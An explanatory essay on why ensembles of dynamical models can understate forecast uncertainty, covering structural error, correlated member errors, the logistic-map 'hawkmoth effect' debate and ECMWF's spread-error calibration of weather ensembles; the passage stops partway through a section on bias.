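# Why simulation ensembles and complex dynamical models can be overconfident

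## Models, ensembles and what their spread measures

A dynamical model is a set of rules for computing a system's next state from its present state, applied step after step. Weather services use such models to forecast tomorrow's rain, epidemiologists to forecast hospital admissions, and climate scientists to project temperatures a century ahead. One run of a model gives one future, so forecasters usually make many runs, changing something each time. These runs form an ensemble, and its spread, usually given as a standard deviation, is how much the runs differ from one another.

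An ensemble's spread contains only the differences that somebody put into the runs. Many people read it as the uncertainty of the forecast, which is only sometimes right. If all the members share a wrong assumption, the error shifts the whole ensemble, which may still be narrow. Statisticians call a forecast calibrated, or reliable, when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecast is overconfident when its stated range contains the truth less often than it should.

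### From a present state to a forecast

Suppose a fishery has a stock of 1,000 tonnes that grows by 10% a year and loses 50 tonnes a year to fishing. Next year's stock is then this year's times 1.1, minus 50. The first step gives 1,050 tonnes, the second starts from 1,050 and gives 1,105, and the tenth gives 1,797. A climate model works in the same way, but with temperatures, winds and ocean currents on a three-dimensional grid instead of one number.

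Uncertainty enters this forecast at four points. One is the starting state: the stock is only an estimate, and the true figure might be 900 tonnes. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, even a tiny error in the starting state grows until the forecast is useless. Another is the parameters, the numbers in the equations that the modeller must set or estimate, here the 10% growth rate. *Framing, Context and Methods*, a 2021 chapter from the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate change, describes how climate modellers choose theirs. Mathematical consistency, physical laws and observations limit the acceptable range for each parameter, and the developers pick values within it that reproduce measurements.

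Another source of uncertainty is the scenario, meaning what people will do. The boats may take 80 tonnes a year instead of 50, and knowing more about fish biology won't settle which. Climate scientists account for this by running their models under several pathways of future emissions, though the IPCC notes that the real world may follow none of them.

The remaining source is the model's structure, meaning the form of the equations and what they include. Suppose that growth slows as the fish become crowded, and the yearly growth rate is 20% × (1 − stock/2,000). At 1,000 tonnes that is again 10%, and the first year's forecast is again 1,050. In the second year the two versions differ by about 5 tonnes, which no survey would detect. After ten years the version with crowding gives 1,438 tonnes and the simple one gives 1,797. The version with crowding eventually levels off near 1,707, while the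 simple one grows forever.

*A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (2026) defines structural errors as mismatches with observations that no change of parameter values can remove. Estevez Moya, Martinuzzi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding the superiority of multi-model ensemble forecasts through reservoir computing* that such errors build up because a slightly wrong model produces a slightly wrong state, and the next step starts from that state and adds the model's error again. A good match to the past also does not show that the parameters are right. *Understanding Perturbed Parameter Ensemble Sensitivities Using A Contrastive Learning Approach* (2026) notes that several combinations of parameters can produce an equally acceptable average climate.

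### What each kind of ensemble varies

An initial-condition ensemble consists of runs of one model from slightly different starting states, with the same structure, parameters and scenario. Its spread measures how much the simulated system fluctuates on its own. In a 100-member ensemble of a single climate model shown in the IPCC chapter, global surface temperature rises over one 11-year period in some members and falls in others, although the long-term trend is upward. Such an ensemble cannot show how the results would change with a different model.

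In a perturbed-parameter ensemble, the modeller keeps one model structure and varies the numbers in it, often by drawing them at random (Monte Carlo sampling). The results give a probability distribution for the future only if the structure and the input ranges are right. If the fishery modeller widens the range of growth rates from 9–11% to 5–15%, the forecasts will spread further apart, even if the evidence about the fish hasn't changed. Making 10,000 runs instead of 100 gives a smoother picture of the same distribution, which still depends on the same assumptions. The IPCC warns that the uncertainty from this kind of ensemble depends on the underlying model and "may well be an underestimation".

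A multi-model ensemble pools models from different teams, usually under one common scenario. It is the only one of these designs that varies model structure, but nobody draws the structures from a list of all possible ones. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes the usual practice in climate research, which is to include the models of whichever teams chose to take part. The climate scientist Reto Knutti called this "model democracy". Many of the models share ancestry and may share biases, so the IPCC says their range need not cover the full uncertainty about how the climate will respond. The range can also be too wide. The latest models' estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, vary more widely than the range the IPCC considers very likely after weighing other evidence.

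### Variance within and between structures

Write Y for the quantity to forecast and M for the model structure. The law of total variance then divides the uncertainty about Y in two:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | M)] + Var(E[Y | M])

Here E means an average and Var a variance, the square of the standard deviation. E[Var(Y | M)] is the variance within a structure, averaged over the structures. Var(E[Y | M]) is the variance of the structures' mean forecasts around their common mean. A forecaster who uses a single structure sets this second term to zero.

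Suppose two equally credible model structures forecast the date of an event. One gives 2030 and the other 2040, each with a standard deviation of 2 years. The variance within each structure is 2² = 4. Each central date is 5 years from their mean of 2035, so the variance between the structures is 5² = 25. The total variance is 29, which gives a combined standard deviation of about 5.4 years. A forecaster who used only one of the structures would report 2 years, even after running it another million times.

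Even if the 2040 structure gets only a 10% chance, the between-structure variance is still 9 and the combined standard deviation is 3.6 years, nearly double what the favoured structure gives by itself. With equal weights, the combined mean is 2035, which is unlikely under either structure. When structures differ this much, the separate forecasts are more informative than their average.

*Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) applies this accounting to a real oil price forecast that was badly wrong. In 1980, a working group of 43 economists and energy experts at Stanford University ran ten leading models of the oil market under 12 scenarios. Their report concentrated on a "reference" scenario, in which the models' predictions for 1986 averaged about $39 a barrel. Draper calculated that the spread of these predictions implied a 90% range of $27 to $51, but the actual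 price was about $13.

Draper put the other 11 scenarios back in, with weights, and added an allowance for the error of each individual prediction, which the group had not assessed. The total variance was 895, of which 354 came from differences between scenarios, 363 from differences between models under the same scenario, and 178 from the individual predictions. The ten models under the reference scenario alone had a standard deviation of $8, or a variance of 64. The spread shown in the report therefore accounted for about a fourteenth of Draper's total variance.

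The crash to $13 was still improbable in the fuller account, whose lowest 1% began at about $14. Draper also chose the weights long after the event, though other choices led to much the same result. But its range now included prices in the teens, and a company or government planning for them would have hedged. All the information was available in 1980, and one of the neglected scenarios resembled what happened.

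A model structure can fit the data well and still have this problem. Draper's other example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed. The forecast temperature at launch was 31 °F, and no earlier shuttle had flown below 53 °F. Draper fitted six statistical models to the record of seal damage on the 23 previous flights. Five of them fitted the data almost equally well and gave nearly the same estimates at the temperatures already flown. At 31 °F, their average estimates of the chance of damage to a given joint ranged from 54% to 97%. Combining the models gave a 90% range of 33% to 100%, while an earlier analysis with one model had given 50% to 100%. The practical conclusion was still that the launch was unacceptably dangerous, and if anything it was firmer.

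The formula covers only the structures that somebody has listed. Draper shows that any such list must be short compared with the range of possible models. For ten yes-or-no observations, the set of all possible probability models has more than 1,000 dimensions, and a standard assumption picks out a subset with only one dimension. Agreeing on the weights is also hard. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) quotes the IPCC's admission that there is "no universal, robust method" for weighting the members of a multi-model ensemble.

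The part of an ensemble's spread that comes from differences between models can shrink for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) compares five conventional atmospheric models with five AI models trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. For monthly temperatures over land from 1979 to 2014, the variance between runs of the same model was 2.84 K² (kelvin squared) in the conventional ensemble and 2.37 K² in the AI ensemble. The gap was much larger for the variance between models, which was 2.18 K² in the conventional ensemble and 0.73 K² in the AI ensemble. According to Landsberg and colleagues, the AI models probably differed less from each other because they had all learned the seasons from the same data.

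In runs with the sea surface 2 K warmer, a condition outside the training data, the variance between the AI models roughly doubled, to 1.42 K² (with a wide margin, 0.78 to 1.70), and one of the five cooled much of the world's land. The models' close agreement on the past did not predict how closely they would agree in a warmer world. Against the ERA5 record, the AI ensemble's spread was too narrow, but the conventional ensemble's was too wide by a larger margin, so the conventional ensemble was not the better calibrated of the two.

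### Errors that the members share

Averaging an ensemble reduces error because models that run too high offset models that run too low. If N members have independent errors that average zero, the typical error of their mean is proportional to 1/√N, so the mean of 100 members would typically have a tenth of the error of a single member. Members that draw on the same data, textbooks and computer code will not have independent errors, so this rule does not apply to them.

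Split each member's error into a part that all members share on a given occasion and a private part that is independent from member to member. Let s² be the variance of a member's total error and r the correlation between the errors of any two members. The shared part then has variance r·s² and each private part (1 − r)s². Averaging divides the variance of the private parts by N and leaves the shared part as it was, so the expected squared error of the ensemble mean is

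s²[r + (1 − r)/N].

The spread behaves differently. Subtract one member's forecast from another's and the shared part drops out, which leaves a variance among the members of

s²(1 − r).

As r rises, the error of the mean grows and the spread shrinks.

If 30 members each have a typical error of s = 1, and their errors have a correlation of r = 0.8, the spread is √0.2, or 0.45. The typical error of their mean is √(0.8 + 0.2/30), or 0.90, twice the spread. If the errors follow a bell curve, a range built from the spread to contain the true value 95% of the time will contain it only about two-thirds of the time. If 30 members have the same spread of 0.45 but fully independent errors, the typical error of their mean is 0.08. The second ensemble's mean is eleven times as accurate as the first's, but someone who sees only the forecasts cannot tell which ensemble is which without a record of outcomes.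 Weather services have such a record and can check their spread against their errors every day, but forecasters of the year 2100 have no outcomes to check against.

The loss can also be expressed as an effective number of members, which *Wave Extremes in the North East Atlantic from Ensemble Forecasts* (2013) defines as the number of uncorrelated members whose mean would have the same variance. In the example this is 1/(0.8 + 0.2/30), about 1.2, so the 30 models are equivalent to little more than one independent model. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, here 1.25. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) had already shown that, in general, a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. The effective number describes the ensemble mean and does not necessarily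 apply to other uses. When the wave study pooled forecasts to estimate rare, extreme waves, the weak correlations between members made no discernible difference.

Where outcomes are known quickly, researchers have measured error correlations not far below 0.8. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports 0.77 for AI language models on forecasting questions, which by the formula above makes three such models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. (The paper gives 1.3, but the formula produces that figure only for an unlimited number of models.) Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, found an average of about 0.60 among models that forecast COVID-19 cases in the United States. Much lower correlations are possible when designers aim for them. Random forests, a machine-learning method, average many decision trees, each grown on a reshuffled copy of the data with a random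 choice of inputs at every branch. According to the textbook chapter *Random Forests*, reshuffling the data alone typically brings the correlation to 0.05 or less.

Nobody knows the correlation r for long-range climate projections. In *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, Jewson and Hawkins (2009) widened the spread of 15 climate models for a given r by dividing the variance among the models by (1 − r). This doubles the standard deviation at r = 0.75 and multiplies it by ten at r = 0.99. They had "no real idea" which value to use and thought 0.99 conceivable. They acknowledged that they had replaced an arbitrary widening of the spread with an arbitrary choice of correlation. That seems fair, but their formula also shows that leaving the spread unchanged amounts to choosing r = 0.

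Correlation also doesn't reveal a constant error that all members share. If every member is always 3 degrees too warm, the error changes neither the correlation nor the spread, and averaging the members doesn't remove it.

Averaging can still help. Estevez Moya and colleagues trained many small neural networks on the same chaotic series, differing only in their random wiring. The average forecast was usually closer to the truth than most individual forecasts because their errors fell on both sides of the true value. But a good score for the average is weaker evidence that the members are independent than it seems. Manski points out that, under squared error, the average forecast can never score worse than the members' average score, even if the members share the same errors. In the example with r = 0.8, the mean has a squared error of 0.81, compared with 1 for the typical member.

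### Sensitivity analysis

Spread measures how much the outputs vary. To find out which assumption is responsible, modellers use sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs or assumptions change. The simplest method is to change one input, rerun the model, and restore that input before changing the next. The first four rows of this table show the results for the fishery.

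| Assumptions | Stock after ten years (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Original: 1,000 tonnes at the start, 10% growth, catch of 50 | 1,797 |
| Start at 900 | 1,537 |
| Growth of 8% | 1,435 |
| Catch of 80 | 1,319 |
| All three changes together | 784 |
| Original numbers, growth slows with crowding | 1,438 |

The catch seems to matter most, but it changed by 60% and the starting stock by only 10%, so the ranking partly reflects the sizes of the changes. More seriously, testing one input at a time would have made the stock's growth look robust. The stock still grows over the decade when any single input changes, but it declines in the row where all three change together.

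Changing all the inputs together, usually by drawing them at random from their ranges, detects such combinations. It takes many runs, since a climate model can have hundreds of adjustable parameters. Phillips's *Monte Carlo Tests of Conclusion Robustness* describes an early application at the British Department of the Environment, where analysts fed random samples of the uncertain data into a global simulation and calculated how much each input contributed to the variance of the results. Sobol indices are a common modern measure of these contributions.

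Both methods keep the equations fixed, so the sensitivities they find depend on those equations. Starting with 100 tonnes fewer fish lowers the ten-year forecast by 260 tonnes in the simple fishery model and by 71 tonnes in the version with crowding. A modeller who had only the simple version might spend the research budget on a better fish count, when it would be more useful to learn whether crowding slows growth. To see that this question matters more, the modeller has to change the model's structure and run it again. Draper regarded this as already part of good applied work, and wanted forecasters to also include the differences between structures in their stated uncertainty.

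## The logistic map, where the true system is known

In real forecasting, nobody knows the system's true equations, so nobody can compare a model's equations with them. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) avoided this problem in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* by inventing a fish pond and specifying both the true equation and the model's. Their thought experiment has three forecasters. The Demon, a figure from the work of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, knows the pond's true equation and exactly how many fish it holds. The Senior Apprentice knows the true equation but can measure the number of fish only roughly. The Freshman Apprentice has the same rough measurement and a slightly wrong equation. All three have unlimited computing power.

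### Two nearly identical equations

Let p be the density of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold, so that p lies between 0 and 1, and let p' be the density a week later. The Freshman uses the logistic map, a textbook equation for a population that outgrows its space:

p' = 4p(1 − p)

The pond really follows

p' = (1 − e)·4p(1 − p) + e·(16/5)·p(1 − 2p² + p³), with e = 0.1.

The second equation can be written in terms of the first. If the Freshman's equation gives m for next week, the true density is m − 0.02·m(1 − m). The gap is widest at m = 0.5, where the true density is 0.495, and is zero when m is 0 or 1. One step of the model is never wrong by more than 0.005, or half a percent of the pond's capacity. Replacing the 4 with another number would not turn the first equation into the second, so the error is in the model's structure rather than its parameter value.

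### Chaos with a perfect model

The table shows the pond's density over ten weeks. The first two columns use the Freshman's equation, with starting densities that differ by 0.001. The last column uses the true equation.

| Week | Model, from 0.200 | Model, from 0.201 | True system, from 0.200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.642 | 0.635 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.919 | 0.925 |
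| 4 | 0.822 | 0.837 | 0.790 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.992 | 0.896 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.129 | 0.931 |
| 10 | 0.148 | 0.989 | 0.754 |

The first two columns show sensitive dependence on the starting state, or the butterfly effect. In a system with this property, every state has others arbitrarily close to it whose paths eventually move far from its own. In the logistic map, the gap doubles each week on average until it is as wide as the range allows.

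Sensitive dependence is central to chaos, but most definitions require more. Mayo-Wilson (2015), in *Structural Chaos*, points out that repeatedly doubling a number also drives nearby values apart, and nobody would call that chaotic. A common extra requirement is mixing, which means that states starting in any small region must eventually reach every other region. The logistic map meets both conditions.

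Chaos makes a single forecast unreliable, but an initial-condition ensemble still gives the right probabilities as long as the equation is correct. The Senior Apprentice draws 1,024 starting densities that fit the measurement and runs each one forward. Each run shows exactly how the density in the pond would have changed from that starting value. If 30% of the runs land in some interval in week 8, then 30% is the right probability for that interval, given what the Senior Apprentice knew in week 0. Chaos widens the spread week by week until the forecast is too vague to use, but it doesn't make the forecast overconfident.

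In *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting*, Bradley, Frigg and colleagues checked this with simulated gamblers who bet against a house that set its odds using a perfect model. The gamblers made no consistently large gains.

### Eight weeks with the wrong equation

Frigg and colleagues then gave both apprentices the same 1,024 starting densities and sorted the results into 32 equal bins. The two distributions overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but barely overlapped after eight. By then, nearly all the Freshman's ensemble members were in the lower half of the range, while nearly all the Senior's were in the upper half. The pond's true density was also in the upper half, so the Freshman had given a very low probability to what happened.

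By week 16 the two distributions had begun to look alike again, because both had spread out towards a long-run pattern that hardly depends on the pond's starting state. The Freshman's forecast by then gave little information about the pond, but it was no longer misleading.

The arithmetic of the two equations explains why the trouble comes in the middle. The model is never too low, and over the long run its one-step error averages 0.0025. Every member of the Freshman's ensemble therefore gets a push in the same direction, which is the kind of shared error that moves an ensemble without widening it. Once made, an error doubles weekly like any other gap, so 0.0025 in week 1 becomes about 0.32 by week 8. (Errors from successive weeks can partly cancel, so this is only a rough guide.)

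The ensemble's spread also doubles, starting from its own initial size. If the members begin within 0.0005 of one another, they cover only about 0.13 of the range by week 8, and the model's error can move all of them away from the true value. If they begin 0.02 apart, they fill the range within about six weeks under either equation, and the two distributions overlap. The ensemble goes badly wrong when the forecaster knows the starting state much more precisely than they know the equation.

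To rule out an unlucky start, Frigg and colleagues repeated the exercise from 2,048 starting distributions. They measured the mismatch in week 8 by the relative entropy,

S = Σ p_F · ln(p_F / p_T),

where p_F and p_T are the Freshman's and the Senior's probabilities for a bin and the sum runs over all the bins. Identical distributions score 0, and the highest score that 1,024 members could register was about 10.4. At a score of 7, the Freshman's favoured outcomes get, on a geometric average, about 1,100 times their true probability. Almost half of the pairs scored 7 or more, and only about a quarter agreed well. Bradley and colleagues describe a similar set of runs as splitting into rough thirds, with dramatic separation in one, milder separation in another and close agreement in the last.

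The failure was common but far from universal, and the Freshman could not have told from the ensemble alone whether a given case was one of the failures.

### The Pond Casino

Frigg and colleagues tested whether the Freshman could avoid the problem by forecasting only four weeks ahead, while the two distributions still look similar. In their test, the Freshman opens a casino where customers bet on which of the 32 bins the pond will be in four weeks later. A winning bet pays the stake divided by the Freshman's probability for that bin, so the odds would be fair if the probabilities were right.

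Nine gamblers who knew nothing about fish started with £1,000 each. In every round, each bet a tenth of their wealth on outcomes within a different range of the casino's probabilities. One bet on outcomes with a probability above 1/2, another on those between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on down to those below 1/256. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had multiplied their money at least tenfold and two had gone broke. When Frigg and colleagues gave the casino £1 million and repeated the game from 2,048 starting distributions, most of the casinos went bankrupt after a few rounds, and the last one failed after 40.

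Two similar distributions can produce such losses because the average return on a bet depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, while a graph shows their difference. Suppose the Freshman gives a bin a probability of 0.001 when the true figure is 0.02. Both bars on the graph are close to zero, but a £1 bet on that bin pays £1,000 and wins one time in 50, so it returns £20 on average. Gamblers don't need to know where these mistakes are if their rule makes them bet on all the unlikely bins.

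The casino is a harsh test because it keeps no margin and, unlike any real bookmaker, never changes its method after a loss. But an insurer that covers rare events can also lose heavily by underestimating a small probability.

Frigg and colleagues also tried to rescue the casino by shortening its odds, so that it treated no event as less likely than some threshold. With a threshold of 0.05 two gamblers still won, and with 0.1 one did. At 0.2 the casino survived, but most of the detail in the forecast was lost. No bin pays more than five times the stake at that threshold, and a customer who wanted to be sure of getting £1 back would have to bet at least £6.40.

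The numbers behind such odds can add up to more than 1 for an event and its opposite, so they are no longer probabilities. Frigg and colleagues accept this because they think a forecaster who knows that the model is wrong is not justified in giving exact probabilities.

### The hawkmoth effect

From the pond, Frigg and colleagues drew a general conclusion. Forecasters tend to assume that a model close to the truth will give forecasts close to the truth, and the pond is a counterexample. They call the failure the hawkmoth effect, a name that Erica Thompson introduced in 2013 by analogy with the butterfly effect. They consider it the more serious of the two. A forecaster can answer the butterfly effect by replacing one forecast with a distribution, but they know of no comparable answer to an error in the equations. Their central claim is very broad: even the slightest structural error compromises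 the ability of a nonlinear model to give probabilities that are fit for decisions. (A nonlinear model is one whose outputs are not simply proportional to its inputs.)

One reply is to run models with many different structures and weight them, as Draper did with the oil forecasts. Frigg and colleagues doubt that this can work in general. Nobody can define the set of all possible models of a pond, there is no natural mathematical way to spread probability over such a set, and the models actually run may not include a correct one. These are good reasons not to expect exact probabilities from a collection of models, but averaging over structures can still improve on using one. In Draper's case it brought the range much closer to what happened.

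Frigg and colleagues recognised that a single invented pond cannot establish a claim about nonlinear models in general, so they turned to the mathematics of structural stability.

A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently similar system behaves in qualitatively the same way. *Climate modelling and structural stability* (Lam, 2021) gives the usual definition of "qualitatively the same", which is that the two systems are topologically conjugate. Systems f and g are topologically conjugate if f = h⁻¹ ∘ g ∘ h, where h is a continuous relabelling of the states with a continuous inverse. This means that the picture of all the paths of one system can be stretched and squeezed, without tearing, into the picture of the other.

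The logistic map is not structurally stable. With 3.83 in place of 4, the fish population settles into a cycle that repeats every three weeks, and no stretching can turn the chaotic behavior at 4 into that cycle. Other values that produce a repeating cycle lie arbitrarily close to 4.

Maurício Peixoto showed in 1962 that structural stability is generic for smooth flows on two-dimensional surfaces, meaning roughly that any such system either is structurally stable or has a stable system arbitrarily close to it. Stephen Smale proved in 1966 that this fails in higher dimensions, where some systems have no stable system near them. Climate models have a great many dimensions, so Frigg and colleagues argued that forecasters should presume a nonlinear model to be structurally unstable until somebody shows otherwise. They thought it plausible that this instability would make probability forecasts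 diverge, but acknowledged that they knew of no rigorous proof.

### What the stability theorems leave open

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) argue in *An antidote for hawkmoths* that the theorems do not establish an equivalent of the butterfly effect for equations. In the butterfly effect that worries forecasters, nearly all the states close to the true one lead to paths that separate exponentially fast. A matching claim about equations would need a measure of how far apart two equations are and a definition of "nearly all" equations, and there is no natural choice of either. Without them, structural instability implies only that *some* of the equations arbitrarily close to the true one behave differently. It does not imply that most of them do, or determine how large the resulting errors are or how fast they grow.

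A slightly wrong model of a structurally unstable system can still make accurate forecasts. Imagine a wheel that makes exactly a quarter turn at every step, so it returns to its starting position after four steps. In a model that turns it by 0.250001 of a circle instead, the wheel takes a million steps to return. The wheel is structurally unstable, because this tiny error makes the model qualitatively wrong. Yet after 1,000 steps the model is off by only a thousandth of a turn, which would be good enough for most purposes.

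Structural stability does not guarantee accurate forecasts either. Some chaotic systems are structurally stable, and in these a path of the true system stays close forever to a model path that begins at a slightly different point. If the two paths begin at the same point, they separate as they do in the pond.

The pond is an awkward example for the argument from stability. Both of its equations describe a single hump that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so by a standard theorem the two are topologically conjugate. The Freshman's model is therefore exactly right qualitatively, but its forecasts still fail because small errors double every week. Smale's theorem also doesn't apply to the pond, because it concerns systems that can run backwards, in which each state has a single predecessor. In the pond, densities of 0.2 and 0.8 both lead to 0.64.

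Mayo-Wilson proved a result closer to what the hawkmoth claim needs. If the true system is chaotic, and scientists keep every model that they cannot distinguish from it with their data and instruments, then those models can lead from the same starting state to any region. But the models include equations that jump abruptly at isolated points, which few scientists would take seriously as laws of nature. This result, too, shows only that some similar models predict badly. Mayo-Wilson grants that the result is an instance of the problem of induction, that any finite record is compatible with many different futures.

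Lam defends part of the original argument. Mathematicians can also define chaos in purely topological terms, so structural stability should not be dismissed for being topological. Qualitative differences can also matter in practice. If the real climate can settle into a different long-run pattern from the model's, a planner needs to know that, whether or not the errors grow exponentially. But Lam also warns against reading Smale's theorem as a statement about "most" systems, and accepts that whole classes of climate models may turn out to be stable. It is therefore worth investigating whether a particular model is stable, but the general possibility of instability is a weak reason to presume that a forecast is bad.

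### Whether the pond is typical

*An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), in its revised form, accepts that model error seems to destroy forecast skill faster than ordinary chaos does in some cases, and asks how common those cases are. The pond is an extreme example in some ways. It can go from half full to full in a single week, and an error doubles with every application of the equation. The Freshman also begins with a very precise measurement, which keeps the ensemble narrow long enough for it to miss the true state.

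In many nonlinear models, errors fade over time. In the fishery model where growth slows with crowding, the stock levels off near 1,707 tonnes. If the equation overstated growth by 1 tonne every year, the true level would be 1,700. Each error fades by about 14% a year near that level, so the total error levels off at about 7 tonnes. The model is nonlinear and structurally wrong, but its forecast is still within half a percent of the true level. This refutes the claim in its broadest form, but the example doesn't cover systems in which errors grow.

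Nabergall and colleagues also object that the argument proves too much. Frigg and his co-authors aimed it at detailed local projections, such as a British project's forecast for the hottest day in London in 2080, and said they did not doubt human-caused warming. But the mathematics does not distinguish a local forecast from a global one, or the end of this decade from the end of the millennium. Scientists need models to attribute warming to its causes, so an argument against all nonlinear models would weaken that attribution too.

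Winsberg and Goodwin argued earlier, and Nabergall and colleagues repeat, that climate projections do not depend on the starting state in the way the pond's forecasts do, because they concern how averages shift as greenhouse gases accumulate. In the pond, the long-run distributions of the two equations did look alike. Frigg and colleagues had anticipated this argument and replied that similar equations need not have similar long-run distributions, and that a climate under changing conditions has no fixed long-run distribution to converge on. Both replies are sound, but they establish only that the averages *may* be wrong, and by an unknown amount.

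### Precision and timescale

Dethier (2021), in *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos*, thinks that both camps have attached too much importance to the comparison with chaos. The solar system is chaotic, but a small difference takes about five million years to grow by a factor of 2.7, so astronomers can predict the positions of the planets very well. Newton's theory of gravity is structurally wrong about Mercury, but its forecast for a century ahead misses by only about a fortieth of the apparent width of the Moon. A system without chaos can also be unpredictable if the forecaster knows too little about its present state. Whether an error matters depends on how far ahead the forecast is and how precise it needs to be.

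Dethier proposes a different test, called safety. A conclusion is safe if it would have nearly the same support under other assumptions that the evidence also makes plausible. A thermometer reading of −5 °C is safe evidence that it is freezing outside, because the thermometer could be off by a few degrees without changing the conclusion. A reading of −1 °C is much less safe.

A derivation in physics can fail the same test even when the system isn't chaotic. A planet's acceleration towards the Sun falls with the square of the distance if its orbit is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, but rises in proportion to the distance if the Sun is at the centre. Seventeenth-century astronomers could barely tell the two orbits apart, so the shape of the orbit alone was poor evidence for the law of gravity.

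This makes the dispute over climate models much narrower. Dethier thinks the hawkmoth arguments explain failures that researchers already know about, but are not evidence of hidden ones. On this reading, the arguments do support low confidence that modellers can make their projections much more precise. A broad conclusion may still hold after changes to a model that would overturn a forecast for one city on one day.

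Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, replied that the criticisms by Winsberg and various co-authors fail. They restated their claim to say that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle its ability to give probabilities fit for decisions. This condition makes the claim more careful than the 2014 version, which was about nonlinear models with the slightest error. But the wheel is structurally unstable too, and the limit this sets on forecasts is so remote that few people would ever reach it.

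The pond example shows that even when a model is within half a percent of the truth at every step, an ensemble of 1,024 runs can give a confident forecast that is wrong after eight steps. Lam observes that neither side denies that structural error is a real worry in some cases. How often it ruins a forecast differs from one system to another and has to be determined empirically. Weather services, for example, use imperfect models of a chaotic atmosphere and can still issue reasonably well-calibrated probabilities several days ahead, because they compare their ensembles with the actual weather and correct them.

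## Weather forecasts, where spread is checked every day

Weather forecasters find out within days whether an ensemble was too narrow and can adjust it until its spread matches its errors. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs one of the leading global ensembles, has done this since the 1990s.

### The spread-error test

If an ensemble is reliable, the real weather behaves like one more member of it. In *Flow-dependent reliability*, Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues (2017) draw the testable consequence that, averaged over many forecasts, the ensemble's standard deviation should match the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of the ensemble mean, which is the square root of its average squared error.

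The limited size of the ensemble calls for a small correction. Suppose the N members and the real outcome are independent draws from one distribution with variance σ². The ensemble mean has a variance of σ²/N and the outcome has a variance of σ², so the expected squared gap between them is σ²(1 + 1/N). The members' average squared distance from their own mean is a little less than σ², namely σ²(1 − 1/N), because they help to determine that mean. The test, in the form given by Roberts and Vitart (2025), in *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts*, is therefore

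√[(N + 1)/(N − 1)] × spread / RMSE = 1.

The correction is 2% for 50 members and 12% for nine. The ensemble is too narrow if the ratio is below 1 and too wide if it is above 1. The 30 models with correlated errors in the earlier example would have a ratio of about 0.5, so the test detects errors that the members share. A constant bias also lowers the ratio.

A forecast can pass the test without being useful. For example, someone who issued the usual range of July temperatures for every day in July would pass. Forecasters therefore aim for the narrowest distribution that is still reliable. They also sort the members from lowest to highest and check where the outcome falls among them. With 50 members there are 51 possible places, all equally likely if the ensemble is reliable, so the outcome should be above every member about 2% of the time.

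### How ECMWF closed the gap

ECMWF's standard measure of large-scale flow is the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, roughly 5.5 km up. In 1996, the ensemble's spread for this height in the Northern Hemisphere matched its error only to about day 2 of the forecast. *Flow-Dependent Reliability* (Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues, 2018) showed that by 2018 the match held to at least day 10 for mid-latitude flow, averaged over the whole year. Spread and error both fell over that period, so the closer match did not come simply from widening the forecasts.

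Better observations and a better model reduced the errors. To make the spread more realistic, ECMWF also changed how it perturbs the starting states. In 1996 it relied on singular vectors, the small changes to the starting state that grow fastest over the next two days. These increased the early spread but did not represent what forecasters knew about the atmosphere.

ECMWF later added an ensemble of data assimilations, each of which combines a short forecast with new observations to estimate the present state of the atmosphere. Rodwell and Wernli (2023), in *Uncertainty growth and forecast reliability during extratropical cyclogenesis*, describe a version with 50 parallel estimates, each using many millions of observations every 12 hours. Each estimate starts from its own previous forecast, and the system adds random errors to its observations to imitate measurement uncertainty. The differences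 between the 50 estimates indicate how uncertain the starting state is. This allowed ECMWF to use weaker singular vectors, though it did not drop them.

The remaining source of spread is random perturbation of the model itself. A global model's grid is too coarse to contain individual clouds, so the model uses approximate formulas for the combined effect of clouds, radiation and turbulence in each grid cell. At every time step, these formulas give rates of change for temperature, wind and humidity. ECMWF's SPPT scheme scales these rates up or down at random, differently in each member. Two members that start from the same state therefore drift apart, and the distance between them represents the error in the formulas. Rodwell and Wernli consider these perturbations important for the growth of spread out to about day 10.

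In late 2011, the short-range spread of ECMWF's ensemble was too small in areas of convection (rising, often stormy air) and too large under clear skies. When Simon Lang at ECMWF switched off the random perturbations in an experiment, the match between spread and forecast error got worse in the convective areas and better in the clear ones. The perturbations helped where the model was most uncertain but were too large elsewhere.

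ECMWF still makes such adjustments. A newer scheme varies individual parameters at random. Some ensemble members had winds near the surface that were too strong, so ECMWF narrowed the range of these variations for its 2026 model upgrade. This reduced the spread in wind speed and kept the ensemble reliable.

Random perturbations partly remedy the structural error that worried Frigg and colleagues. They don't repair the equations. In the pond, they would have widened the Freshman's ensemble without moving it back towards the truth, making the forecast vaguer but less badly wrong. It is hard to know how much noise to add, but weather forecasters can learn this from their past errors.

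### What an average match can hide

A match over a whole year can conceal faults in particular kinds of weather. To find them, Rodwell and Wernli extended the test to allow for bias and for uncertainty about what the weather had really been:

error² = spread² + uncertainty of the truth² + bias² + residual

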